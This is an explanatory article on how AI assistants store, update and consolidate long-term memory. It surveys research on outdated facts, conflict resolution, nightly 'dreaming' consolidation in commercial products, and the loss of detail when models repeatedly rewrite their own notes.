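CUPMEM used about two million tokens per case, at least 13 times the length of the history. Chao and colleagues put its cost with GPT-4o-mini at $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Its scheme is also fixed, so it can only trace effects between domains that its designers thought of.

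*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a method that checks for outdated facts after the model drafts an answer. The model lists the facts that the draft relies on and marks each as valid, stale or unknown. If the draft recommends a gym in Lisbon, where the user used to live, the outdated address is easy to find. But a draft answer to an open question often doesn't state the facts it relies on, and the unstated facts are often the ones that have changed.

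### An old fact beside the new one

In the simplest case, the search finds both the old and the new fact, and the model only has to use the new one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu et al., 2026) isolated this step using part of MemoryAgentBench, a test with long lists of numbered statements in which a higher number means a newer fact. In one statement, the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* is Pierre Beaumarchais, and in a later one it is Thomas Kyd, so Kyd is the right answer in the test.

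For 74 such questions, the researchers gave the model the latest statement and three unrelated ones. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, answered every question correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3's to 87.8%, and all 50 errors gave the outdated value. The researchers had told both models in the prompt that higher-numbered statements were newer.

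However, Beaumarchais did write the play, and many of the outdated values in the test match what a model learned in training. The drop could come partly from the model's general knowledge. An assistant's model hasn't learned from training that the user lives in Lisbon, so the effect might be smaller for facts like that.

Murshed's StaleBench instead uses real changes from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It contains 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the team a cyclist rode for, and reserves 468 of them for the final test. Embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions.

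Murshed then gave the top five results to Qwen2.5-14B:

| How the software chose the results | Current fact ranked first | Correct answers, no dates | Correct answers, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46% | 56% | 96% |
| Similarity, then the newer of the top two first | 93% | 33% | 96% |
| Matching the subject's name, newest first, old versions kept | 99% | 33% | 98% |
| The same, with old versions removed | 99% | 98% | 98% |

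Moving the newest fact to the top made Qwen2.5's answers worse. The last two methods returned the same first result for every question, so the 65-point gap between them must come from the old versions further down. GLM-4.6, a larger model, had a smaller gap of 29.5 points. When Murshed reversed the order so that the newest fact came last, sorting improved Qwen2.5's answers. Without dates, the model may take the last statement it reads as the latest.

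Showing the year removed nearly all of the difference and adds almost no overhead, but it requires a store that returns dates. In the two open-source releases of Mem0 that Murshed tested, searches didn't return the period in which a fact was true. On a smaller set of 150 facts, 72% of answers were correct with the older release, which could still update and delete, compared with 63% with the newer one and 57% with plain similarity search.

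To remove an old version, the software also has to recognise that two statements concern the same fact. When later statements used a short form of the name ("Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard), exact name matching ranked the current fact first 17% of the time, down from 97%. Matching by embedding similarity, which many memory stores use, fell from 86% to 51%. The best method tested, which matched short forms to a list of known aliases in both the stored statements and the question, still reached 91%.

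### Whether larger models rely less on stale notes

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested whether the problem disappears as models grow, using four versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

In half of the 300 scenarios, the model had to act on a stored fact that was out of date, such as the user's usual airline. All four versions of the model followed the outdated fact 92% to 100% of the time. This is unsurprising, because the prompt didn't include the current one. When the memory contained both the old and the current value, the two smaller versions chose the old one half the time, and the two larger versions almost never did.

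In the other scenarios, the prompt also included an authoritative source, such as a calendar with the right meeting room. The smallest model followed a plain outdated note in 19% of cases, and the other three never did. The researchers then made the note look more and more current, for instance by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. When the note was most misleading, the smallest model followed it in 63% of cases, and the other three, in order of increasing size, did so in 72%, 93% and 100%.

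Larger models read dates more accurately, so they relied less on a note that was plainly old and more on an old note wrongly given a new date. A difference of one day was enough to produce this effect. The Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were also strongly affected by a later date, but the smallest of the three Llama models hardly was.

Such dates occur in practice because any edit to a note in Claude Code updates its date. It would be safer to store two dates, one for when the user gave the information and one for the last edit.

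Hu and Ramachandran also tested two fixes. Adding sources and correct dates raised the largest model's accuracy from 41% to 95% and the smallest model's from 49% to 79%. Removing the outdated entry brought all four models to at least 95%, so small models benefit most when the conflict is resolved before they read the store.

These models are all much smaller than those behind the leading assistants. STALE includes larger ones, and within a family the bigger model scored higher overall. Qwen3.5 scored 14.6% with 9 billion parameters and 31.3% with 27 billion, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% and the smaller Flash-Lite scored 22.4%. But the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 still accepted an outdated premise in at least 96% of cases.

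### A model's judgement or a fixed rule

If models are so easily misled, a program could choose the current fact for them. It would group entries by a key, such as the user's home city, and take the latest. *MemTxn* (2026) writes the rule as

$$\text{Resolve}(C_\kappa) = \arg\max_{q \in C_\kappa} \nu(q)$$

where *C*<sub>κ</sub> is the set of entries with the key κ and ν(*q*) is the position of entry *q* in time.

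The rule does well on MemoryAgentBench. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) reports that the rule gave 88% correct answers on the longest lists, of 262,000 tokens, compared with 60% for GPT-4o with the full text in its window. In *TEPA* (2026), the rule scored 89% on a short list, the same as a more elaborate method of revoking old memories, while a store that only added entries scored 58%.

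In this benchmark, the statement with the highest number is correct by definition, so a program that compares numbers has an obvious advantage. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) tested where the gain comes from. They gave GPT-4o-mini ten statements from the longest list, and it got 61% of answers right when it answered directly. Accuracy rose to 82% when the model first listed every statement that matched the question, whether a program or the model then picked the one with the highest number. Across all four list lengths, the program's lead over the model was only two percentage points.

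Models can compare dates well enough, but they do worse when they have to find the relevant statements, ignore what they know from training and choose the latest in one step. A program has other advantages, because it always makes the same choice from the same list and people can check how that choice was made. Letting a model edit the memory can also cause damage that a rule about dates would not. In Murshed's test of ERASE, a method in which a model reviews the five entries closest to each new statement, Qwen2.5-14B deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention. For 13% of the facts, the search no longer returned any version.

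On LongMemEval, which has more natural conversations, Reddy and Challaram's rule gave no advantage. It answered 26 of 45 questions about changed facts correctly, and the model answering directly got 29, a difference that could be due to chance. In one of its errors, the rule returned the user's current situation when the question was about the previous one.

### When the latest statement isn't the current fact

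The rule assumes that every new statement about a key is meant to replace the last one. MemoryAgentBench is built that way, but people don't talk like that. After the move to Oslo, the user or someone else might write any of these:

- "I basically live at the airport now." This is a joke.
- "If I lived in Bergen, I'd need a better coat." Extraction may drop the "if".
- "I'm in Stockholm until Friday." This should change restaurant tips for a few days, but not the home address.
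- "I've just moved to Porto." Rita wrote this in an email that the user forwarded.

In August the user might also upload an old lease for the Lisbon flat. If the software goes by the date of the upload, it will wrongly record that the user has moved back to Portugal.

Each of these could store the wrong city under the right key with the newest date. A model can probably recognise most of them from the original message, but is much less likely to once the store contains only "lives in Bergen". Preferences cause similar problems. *MemConflict* (2026) distinguishes conflicts that depend on a condition from real updates. If the user likes short emails to clients and asks for a long one to a colleague, both preferences are valid.

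It makes sense to use a language model for questions of meaning (who is speaking, about whom, how seriously, and how long the claim is meant to hold) and a program for comparing dates. *LatticeMind* (2026) comes close to this. A program compares claims with the same key by strength of evidence and date, and calls a language model only if that comparison doesn't settle which claim to keep as current. The losing claim stays in the store, marked as superseded or contested.

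Sometimes neither a model nor a rule can determine which of two conflicting facts is correct until more evidence arrives. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 cases in which two reports placed the same object in different locations, with no sign of which was newer or more reliable. A later check then settled where the object was. A system that recorded both reports as contested, and then recorded the result of the check, answered 97.9% of the questions correctly afterwards. Graphiti, which had usually picked one report as soon as the second arrived, answered 39.3% correctly. In *StateFuse* (2026), agents could verify a disputed fact before acting on it. Agents that saw only the latest entry acted confidently on a wrong entry in 40% of cases, while those that saw the conflict never did.

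A personal assistant can verify a fact by asking the user, "Have you moved to Oslo already?" But it first has to notice that the fact needs checking. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a program that looked for opposing words in the stored texts detected only 18% of the conflicts.

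## Background consolidation between sessions

An assistant can ask about a conflict between two notes only if it has both in context, and during an ordinary session it usually doesn't. Suppose that in March the assistant saves "prefers short emails". In April the user cuts one of its drafts in half, and it saves "keep emails under five sentences". In May the user asks for a full account of a project to send to Rita, and it saves "wants detailed emails". Each note was reasonable when it was saved, but by June the store contains two versions of the same preference and a third note that seems to contradict them.

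Anthropic's *Dreams*, a guide for developers, traces the problem to the way agents write, which it calls "local and incremental". When a model saves a note, it knows the current conversation, the index, and whatever files it happened to open. To be sure that a fact is new, it would have to search before every write, and the search can miss. If a user mentions the same fact in *n* sessions, and the assistant overlooks the existing note with probability *p*, the store ends up with about

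$$1 + (n-1)\,p$$

copies. Thirty mentions and one oversight in ten make about four. (The true number is a little lower, because several copies are easier to find than one.) Sessions that run at the same time add to this, since neither can read what the other hasn't saved yet.

A model that later reads many sessions together can merge the copies and find patterns that no single session shows. Suppose the user moved the price to the top of a proposal on March 3, April 14 and May 20. The model can recognize this as a habit only by reading the three transcripts together. If they also show that all three proposals went to the same client, the rule should be narrower. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) gives other examples: recurring mistakes, workflows that several agents arrive at separately, and preferences shared across a team. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents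 ‘dream’* (2026) notes that compaction works on a single conversation with a single agent. It therefore finds none of these patterns.

### Reflection in a simulated town

An early version of the idea comes from *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), which describes the simulated town whose formula ranks memories by recency, importance and relevance. Each inhabitant had a complete record of what it had observed, but still drew poor conclusions. When asked which acquaintance he would most like to spend an hour with, a student named Klaus chose Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbour. Wolfgang appeared most often in Klaus's records, but the two only passed each other. Maria would have been a better choice because she also spends her days on research, although no single record mentions a shared interest.

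The software therefore has the inhabitants reflect from time to time:

1. It adds up the importance ratings of new events and starts a reflection when the sum exceeds 150. This takes about thirty events rated 5 out of 10, and happened two or three times per simulated day.
2. A language model reads the 100 latest records and proposes three questions that they could answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about.
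3. The software searches the inhabitant's whole memory for each question, which brings in older records and earlier reflections.
4. The model draws five conclusions from the results and cites the numbers of the records that support each one.

With these reflections in his memory, Klaus chose Maria. The software stores each conclusion next to the observations, with pointers to its evidence, so someone who doubts that Klaus loves research can check what that conclusion was based on. Later reflections can build on earlier ones, which lets the model reach more general conclusions but also allows one mistaken conclusion to support several others.

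Reflection only adds entries. It would have found the user's habit with prices, but the three notes about emails would still be there.

### Working before the question arrives

In the simulated town, reflection happens while life goes on. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, moved such work to the hours when nobody is waiting for an answer. Several of them had also developed MemGPT. They start from the observation that a request usually combines a context *c*, such as a document or a conversation history, with a question *q*, and that the context often exists long before the question. Normally a model sees both at once and reasons about them with a budget of *B* tokens. With sleep-time compute, it first rewrites the context without knowing the question, and then needs only a smaller budget *b*:

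$$S(c) \to c' \qquad\qquad T_b(q, c') \to a \qquad (b \ll B)$$

*S* is the preparation, *c′* the rewritten context, *T* the reasoning once the question is known, and *a* the answer.

To test this, Lin and colleagues split mathematics problems into a context, which the model sees first, and a question, which comes later. In one context, Alice and Bob take turns removing either 1 or 4 tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The model can work out in advance that the player whose turn it is loses if the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. When it is then asked for how many stacks of up to 2,024 tokens Bob can force a win, it only has to count the stacks with those remainders, which gives 404 + 405 = 809.

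On 7,500 school-level problems and 60 competition problems, models that prepared before the question arrived needed only about a fifth as many tokens afterward to reach the same accuracy. OpenAI's o1 gained much less than the others. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on the school-level problems and 18% on the competition problems, but five parallel preparations generally worked better than ten. On the school-level problems, models allowed to use many tokens after the question did slightly better without preparation, perhaps because the prepared notes include a lot that the question doesn't need.

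Whether the method saves money depends on how many questions share a context. Lin and colleagues assume that a token costs ten times as much when a user is waiting for it. If the preparation takes *s* tokens and serves *N* questions, the costs per question are

$$\text{with preparation: } \frac{s}{N} + 10\,b \qquad\qquad \text{without: } 10\,B$$

For example, if *s* = 10,000, *b* = 100 and *B* = 500, a single question costs 11,000 units with preparation and 5,000 without. With ten questions, preparation cuts the cost per question from 5,000 to 2,000, a factor of 2.5. Lin and colleagues measured savings of up to 2.5 times with ten questions per context.

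Lin and colleagues also found that preparation helped more when questions were easier to predict from their context. They used another model to estimate each question's predictability and divided the questions into five groups, and the benefit rose with the predictability of the group. An assistant preparing on Sunday night can safely guess that the user will ask about Monday's calls. It would not guess that the user will ask for a macaron recipe, so its preparation would probably not have brought up the nut allergy.

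A test with software projects gave weaker results. Agents had to add features that involved at least three files, and Lin and colleagues checked only whether the agents edited the right files. Agents that had explored the project beforehand needed up to a third fewer tokens for the same score, but with a large budget they did worse than agents that had not, and they tended to edit too many files.

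These experiments are often used to justify consolidating memory in the background, and they do show that idle time is useful. But the contexts were short, correct and unchanging, whereas a memory store after six months contains errors and contradictions. Lin and colleagues' instructions to the model are a little worrying in this respect. They told it to write down the most likely new fact when new information suggests that an old memory may have changed. At the lowest budget, they also told the answering model not to recompute anything it finds in the notes. Relying on the notes saves tokens in a mathematics problem, but in a memory store it could mean that a guess about the user's dentist is treated as a fact and never checked.

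### ChatGPT's path to dreaming

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT moved from writing memories during conversations to compiling them afterwards. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories, a list the model wrote to while chatting. The model relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July, so it didn't save most of what users mentioned in passing. The entries also became outdated.

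In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that goes through past chats to determine what ChatGPT should remember about the user. Users no longer had to ask ChatGPT to remember something. This version wasn't good enough to replace the list of saved memories, so it supplemented the list. The June 2026 version is built on dreaming, and OpenAI evaluated it without the saved list against the two earlier systems.

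The new version also revises memories as time passes. After the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT again suggests restaurants near the user's home when asked for takeaway food. The planned move to Oslo would likewise become a past event in July, without the user saying anything. This solves the problem of facts that expire by date. But if the landlord in Oslo had cancelled and the user hadn't told ChatGPT, the revised note would record a move that never happened, which is worse than an outdated plan. OpenAI doesn't explain how the process distinguishes a trip that took place from one that was cancelled.

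OpenAI evaluates memory on three goals:

- **Carrying context forward.** A user who has discussed an underwater camera before asks what else to buy for it, and the answer should fit that camera.
- **Following preferences and constraints.** A vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. This also covers instructions such as never mentioning a certain person again, and preferences that a user only implies, for example by living near San Francisco.
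- **Staying current.** The right answer depends on how much time has passed, as with the trip to Singapore.

OpenAI reports gains on all three goals, but it used its own tests. It also doesn't say whether the same language model answered the questions for all three systems, so part of the gain may come from newer models. None of the goals measures whether ChatGPT brings up personal details where they don't belong, which memory systems with elaborate user profiles often did in *OP-Bench*. Testing only the answers can also miss false entries in memory that are unrelated to the questions.

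Users can check some of this on a page that summarises ChatGPT's memory of them. They can correct it, add to it, and say which topics ChatGPT should raise and when. The new page shows highlights instead of the individual entries in the old saved list, so small errors are probably harder to notice.

Running such a process for hundreds of millions of people is expensive. OpenAI says it began offering dreaming to free users only after cutting the computing power needed to serve them to about a fifth of its earlier level.

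### A second store to review

In May 2026, Anthropic announced its version for developers who run agents on its servers. It calls each run a dream. The developer chooses a memory store, 1 to 100 past sessions, and a Claude model. Claude then reads the transcripts and reorganises a copy of the store, leaving the original unchanged. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it found in the sessions.

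A dream takes from a few minutes to a few hours. When it finishes, the developer can inspect the new store and attach it to future sessions, or delete it. If the dream fails or the developer cancels it, the half-finished copy remains for inspection. Anthropic keeps a transcript of the dream, so the developer can see what Claude read before it made a change. According to Anthropic, developers can skip the review and let dreaming update the memory automatically.

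This protects the old notes well, but someone has to review the changes. Comparing two stores with hundreds of files is tedious, and a missing qualifier is as hard to spot here as in any other note. Agents may also keep writing to the original store while the dream is running. The copy dates from the start of the run, so it presumably lacks these newer notes, and a developer who simply swaps the stores would lose them.

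Developers can steer a dream with general instructions, such as to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. Requests to change a particular sentence usually have no effect, because Claude writes the new store from all the material rather than editing line by line. Developers have to make such changes directly in the finished store.

The cost of a dream grows roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions. Reading a hundred sessions of 100,000 tokens each just once takes ten million tokens. Anthropic charges its standard rates, so developers don't get the tenfold discount for idle time that Lin and colleagues assumed. It advises developers to start with a small batch and check the quality. As of late 2026, dreams are a research preview.

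The only figure for dreaming in Anthropic's announcement comes from Harvey, a customer that makes AI for lawyers. Harvey reports that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in its own tests with dreaming, because they remembered things like workarounds for certain file types. A sixfold rise means the agents completed at most about a sixth of the tasks before. Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate, the number of tasks, or what the agents had to do. It also doesn't say whether the agents already had a memory store. If they didn't, ordinary notes, rather than dreaming, might have produced much of the gain.

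### What OpenClaw promotes at night

OpenClaw takes a more cautious approach. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* cites both sleep-time compute and Generative Agents as influences, but it gives the model much less freedom than the other two systems do. By default, OpenClaw runs a sweep every night at three, in three phases:

1. In the light phase, the software goes through recent daily notes, transcripts of conversations, and records of which notes came up in searches. It removes duplicates and makes a list of candidates.
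2. In the REM phase, it summarises recurring themes. Candidates that come up in either of these phases get a small bonus later.
3. In the deep phase, it scores the candidates and adds the strongest to the long-term file, MEMORY.md. Neither of the other phases can change this file.

Suppose a daily note from June reads "Rita checks the price before a proposal goes out", and the assistant has come across it several times while working on different proposals. The score is a weighted sum of six signals between 0 and 1:

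| Signal | What it measures | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the note matched the searches that found it | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.270 |
| Frequency | How many signals it has collected | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.192 |
| Query diversity | How many different searches found it | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| Recency | How fresh it is | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| Consolidation | How strongly it recurs over several days | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
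| Conceptual richness | How many concepts it touches | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.767** |

If the note had recurred on enough days to reach the full value for consolidation, its total would be 0.817. Both scores pass the current threshold of 0.75, listed in OpenClaw's *Memory*, the reference page for its memory commands. The note also needs at least three recalls and three different queries.

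The threshold has changed more than once. In April 2026, OpenClaw offered several modes with thresholds between 0.75 and 0.85, and the strictest would have rejected the note with either score. In the July edition of OpenClaw's *Memory*, the threshold for the nightly sweep was 0.80, so the note would have passed only with the higher score. Dreaming was off by default at the time. OpenClaw documents these numbers without test results, so they look like reasonable guesses that its developers adjust as they go.

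Recency has a half-life of 14 days, so if nothing else changes, the score of 0.767 drops below 0.75 within three days. A note may therefore never get in if it misses one or two sweeps, for example because the computer was off.

Once a candidate has passed, the software rereads the daily note in case someone has changed or deleted the line. A language model then receives the candidates, except those from untrusted sources, compares them with MEMORY.md, and decides whether to add each one, merge it with an existing entry, or let it supersede one. The model returns only these decisions, and a program carries them out using the text of the original notes, so that the model doesn't gradually rephrase entries night after night.

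The program rejects a rewrite if it is too long for the file's budget, lacks a reference to the source of a promoted note, or removes more than a quarter of the existing entries. If the program rejects the rewrite or the model is unavailable, OpenClaw adds new entries to the end of the file instead. It saves the old version of the file before each rewrite and lists the changes in DREAMS.md, where the user can also read a short diary entry about the night. The one-quarter limit applies to each rewrite separately, so seven nights of maximum cuts could reduce 60 entries to nine.

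When the assistant recalls a note, the text appears in that session's transcript, and a sweep could mistake it for new evidence that the note is true. As another safeguard, OpenClaw removes recalled text before it looks for new candidates. This would have only partly helped with the mistaken move to Oslo, because the assistant's own remarks about Norwegian dentists would still be in the transcripts.

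A harder problem is that the score mostly favors notes that the assistant already finds. Rita's price check scores well because it comes up every time a proposal goes out. The user mentioned the nut allergy once, and no search has returned it since, so it will probably fail the requirement for three different queries, even though it belongs in the long-term file far more than most notes that pass. The assistant has to save such facts directly to that file when it hears them.

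### Reorganising a memory when it is used

Consolidation that runs only at night leaves the store unchanged all day, even if the assistant keeps retrieving the same disorganised memories. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead has each retrieval trigger a small reorganisation. The idea comes from neuroscience, where experiments suggest that recalling a memory makes it temporarily changeable.

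Their system, REALM, keeps memories in a graph whose links have weights between 0 and 1. After answering a question, a language model looks at the entries it retrieved and decides which links between them to add, strengthen or weaken. It leaves the entries' text alone. For a link of weight *w* and a decision made with confidence *c*, the new weight is

$$w' = w + \eta\,c, \qquad \eta = \begin{cases} 0.8 & \text{add} \\ 1 - w & \text{strengthen} \\ -(w - w_{\min}) & \text{weaken} \end{cases}$$

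where *w*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest weight allowed. If the note about Rita's price check helped to answer a question about the Almeida proposal, the model might strengthen the link between them from 0.5 to 0.9, with a confidence of 0.8. Song and colleagues say that this rule protects the graph from isolated retrievals. But a single confident decision covers 80% of the distance to the maximum, so the protection depends on the model not being confident when it is wrong.

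On LoCoMo, REALM answered 76.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.8% for MAGMA, the best of the other systems. REALM still scored 74.0% without reorganisation, so most of its lead came from elsewhere. On LongMemEval, reorganisation raised REALM's score from 63.0% to 65.1%, a gain of about ten questions that put it ahead of Zep at 63.8%. REALM did much worse than MAGMA on questions about preferences, scoring 37% to MAGMA's 73%. GPT-4o-mini both answered the questions and judged the answers in these tests. The gains on LoCoMo persisted when Song and colleagues shuffled the order of the questions.

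Reorganisation after a retrieval is quick and concentrates on entries that matter in practice, but it adds work for a model after each question and reaches only what a search has returned. After the user moves to Oslo, nobody asks about the Lisbon parking permit, so its links stay unchanged. A scheduled pass over the whole store, like one of Anthropic's dreams, can connect the unfinished permit application with the move. OpenClaw's sweep also runs on a schedule, but it relies heavily on what the assistant looked up during the day, so it would probably miss the permit too.

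## How repeated rewriting damages memory

A pass over the whole store can connect the parking permit with the move to Oslo, but it also lets the model change notes that were fine as they were. Suppose each nightly rewrite keeps a given detail with a probability of 99%. After six months, the chance that the detail is still there is

$$0.99^{180} \approx 0.16$$

When a model rewrites a memory, it drops some kinds of detail more readily than others and can add errors. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how an agent's lessons change when a model keeps updating them.

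The researchers worked mainly in five environments. ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments) are text-based worlds, WebShop is a simulated online shop, and AppWorld has everyday tasks in apps such as email and payments. ARC-AGI consists of puzzles in which a model must work out from examples how one grid of coloured cells turns into another. For ARC-AGI, the researchers generated a stream of puzzles from six known families to check whether the lessons distinguished between the families.

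The memory methods all turn records of past tasks into lessons. Agent Workflow Memory writes routines, CLIN writes rules about which actions a goal requires, Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a single document after every task, and ACE adds short items to a list. In the clearest tests, the researchers supplied only successful attempts or correct solutions, so flawed input can't explain the damage.

### Lessons that helped at first

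On ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini updated its lessons after every four episodes. The agent's score rose until about step 20 and then declined through step 100. This happened at every memory size, and in some cases the agent ended up scoring lower than it did without a memory. In a related run, the model went through 485 episodes twenty times. The average test score, which can be negative, was 7.5 after the first round, −7.7 after the tenth and −8.7 after the twentieth.

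On WebShop, Agent Workflow Memory's score fell from 0.64 out of 1 with lessons from 8 examples to 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. GPT-5.4-mini scored between 0.44 and 0.51 whether it was given 16, 32, 64 or all of the episodes, but 0.23 when it was given the workflows. GPT-5-mini scored higher with the workflows (0.59) than with all of the episodes (0.53), but highest with 32 episodes (0.63).

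To save space, a model had summarised each of these episodes once, but it never merged them. The comparison is therefore between summarising each episode separately and repeatedly condensing many episodes together.

### The same episodes in one update or in many

Updating the lessons batch by batch lowered ALFWorld scores by 17 to 38 points compared with writing them from the whole pool at once. Zhang and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles it had already solved without a memory, and gave it the correct solutions to learn from. After updating its memory once from the whole pool of solutions, it solved 18 of the 19. When it updated its memory after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved 10.

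This overstates the effect, because some of the original successes were probably luck. Over ten repetitions, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% after the single update and 55.8% after many. The researchers also tested it on 33 puzzles that it solved at least half the time without a memory. It averaged 58.5% on these without a memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

The drop after one round was small, but the memory had made most of the puzzles easier for GPT-5.4 and kept it from solving a third of them. It solved 22 of the 33 puzzles about 83% of the time. It failed the other 11 in all ten runs, which would almost never happen by chance with puzzles it normally solves half the time.

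Order matters partly because the model reads its earlier lessons when it writes new ones, so an early mistake can influence all the later ones. How tasks are grouped also matters. Separate updates for each type of task produced better lessons than joint updates, and mixing types within a batch sped up the decline.

Updates for one task can also overwrite what the agent learned from another. In a series of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent that kept revising one shared set of lessons ended 203 points behind an agent that wrote new lessons for each task. On ARC-AGI, an agent lost some of the earlier benefit after a single switch to another type of puzzle.

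Long prompts don't explain these losses. When Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt with unrelated puzzles to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points.

### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

The researchers traced the damage to three mechanisms:

- **Grouping the wrong episodes.** When GPT-5.4 had to consolidate after every eight puzzles, it often merged different families. One of its rules correctly said to keep the objects inside a frame and delete the rest. But the model had added a search for objects of the same shape outside the frame, and a coloured mark in the centre of each match. These steps came from other families, and no puzzle in the set needed the combination.
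- **Losing the conditions.** A ScienceWorld lesson recommended a lighter, fire source or oven for changing the state of a substance. This is useful for melting and boiling but misleading for freezing.
- **Fitting the examples too closely.** When GPT-5-mini kept seeing puzzles of one kind, it continued to solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In ALFWorld, a lesson about heating objects ended with putting the mug in the cabinet, although other tasks of this type end at a countertop or a shelf.

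A rule can have many votes and still become vague as it is rewritten. ExpeL, a method that keeps a list of rules and counts votes for each, started with a specific rule for tasks in which the agent must examine one object with another. After 200 updates, that rule had become advice to "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which is too general to help with any task. It had 99 votes because the count carried over each time the model replaced the text.

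Rewriting could damage the three notes about the length of the user's emails in the same way. A model might merge them into "prefers concise but thorough emails". That note would be hard to dispute, but it would omit the fact that the detailed email was for Rita.

### From 18,282 tokens to 122

A single rewrite can also delete most of a memory and make the agent less accurate, a failure that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*. When they tested Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, the memory document contained 18,282 tokens at step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the document in 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any memory.

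Rewriting can damage memory with other methods too. In one of the ALFWorld runs by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, GPT-5-nano merged 50 entries into one, cutting the text from 48,506 characters to 1,960. Qwen3.5-27B completed 37 of 48 tasks with the old memory and 24 with the new one.

ACE, short for Agentic Context Engineering, avoids rewriting the whole text:

1. The model attempts a task and notes which items in its playbook were helpful or misleading.
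2. In a separate call, it reviews the attempt and extracts lessons.
3. In another call, it turns these lessons into a few short items.
4. An ordinary program adds the items to the playbook. Each has its own identifier and two counters, for how often it helped and how often it did harm. The program also removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings.

Items that the update doesn't concern keep their wording. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, ACE reached 76.2% with these small edits and 67.3% without them.

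ACE still depends on reliable feedback. In a test where it labelled financial documents and updated its playbook as it went, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when ACE could see the correct answers, but fell to 67.3% when it couldn't. A personal assistant often has no correct answer to compare its work with, because a user who dislikes a draft may rewrite it without saying so.

ACE's performance can also decline over a long run. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld, its score after 400 steps was 50 points below its best. With Claude Sonnet 5, the drop was 10 points. Small edits prevent a sudden collapse, but a playbook can still fill up with bad items.

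### Which edits do the damage

Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked for the harmful part of an update by giving GPT-5.4 the same ARC-AGI puzzles one at a time and changing what it could see and do when it updated its lessons. Without a memory, it solved 38.6% of the test puzzles.

| What the model could do | Correct after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Read the old lessons and rewrite them | 43.2% |
| Read the old lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0% |
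| Read the old lessons, add new ones and delete old ones | 64.0% |
| Add new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and use the solved puzzles directly | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting in place the most damaging step, but the table doesn't show this clearly. Forbidding it gained 6.8 points, no more than the standard deviation between runs. Hiding the old lessons gained another 20, so reading earlier mistakes seems to have done more harm.

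Hiding the old lessons isn't practical, however, because a model that can't see them can't avoid repeating them. With batches of eight puzzles, the store grew until it no longer fit in the context window. Hiding the lessons didn't help with these batches, and adding and deleting whole entries worked best, at 66%. Waiting for more evidence before updating also helped, and with rewriting allowed, updates after every 32 puzzles led to 59.0%.

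Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, report a similar result from IBM's own agents. They first asked a model to condense 290 lessons into a small set of highly relevant rules. The model wrote twelve rules, which read well and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on AppWorld by 2.9 points. They then let the model merge only lessons that gave the same instruction, which left 191 guidelines and increased the gain to 9.5 points. Of these guidelines, 144 were each based on a single lesson, and a model asked for a tidy summary would probably drop most of them.

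A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with about 29 selected guidelines (55.4%) than with all 199 of its own (51.2%). An assistant can therefore keep rare lessons in its store, as long as it doesn't load all of them for every task.

### Keeping the episodes

An agent can recover from a bad rewrite if the original episodes are still in the store. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues let agents choose between keeping, deleting and consolidating episodes, the agents kept many and consolidated few. Most of the benefit came from reading the episodes. Agents that read only the lessons consolidated from them did no better than agents without a memory, and turning consolidation off didn't hurt performance. The freedom to choose was less important. In ten repeated runs, agents that decided when to consolidate didn't consistently beat agents that had to do it every time.

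An ARC-AGI episode is unusually easy to reuse because it contains a working program for a puzzle from the same family. When the episodes described the solutions in words instead of code, accuracy was 70.4%, about the same as with the best lessons in the table.

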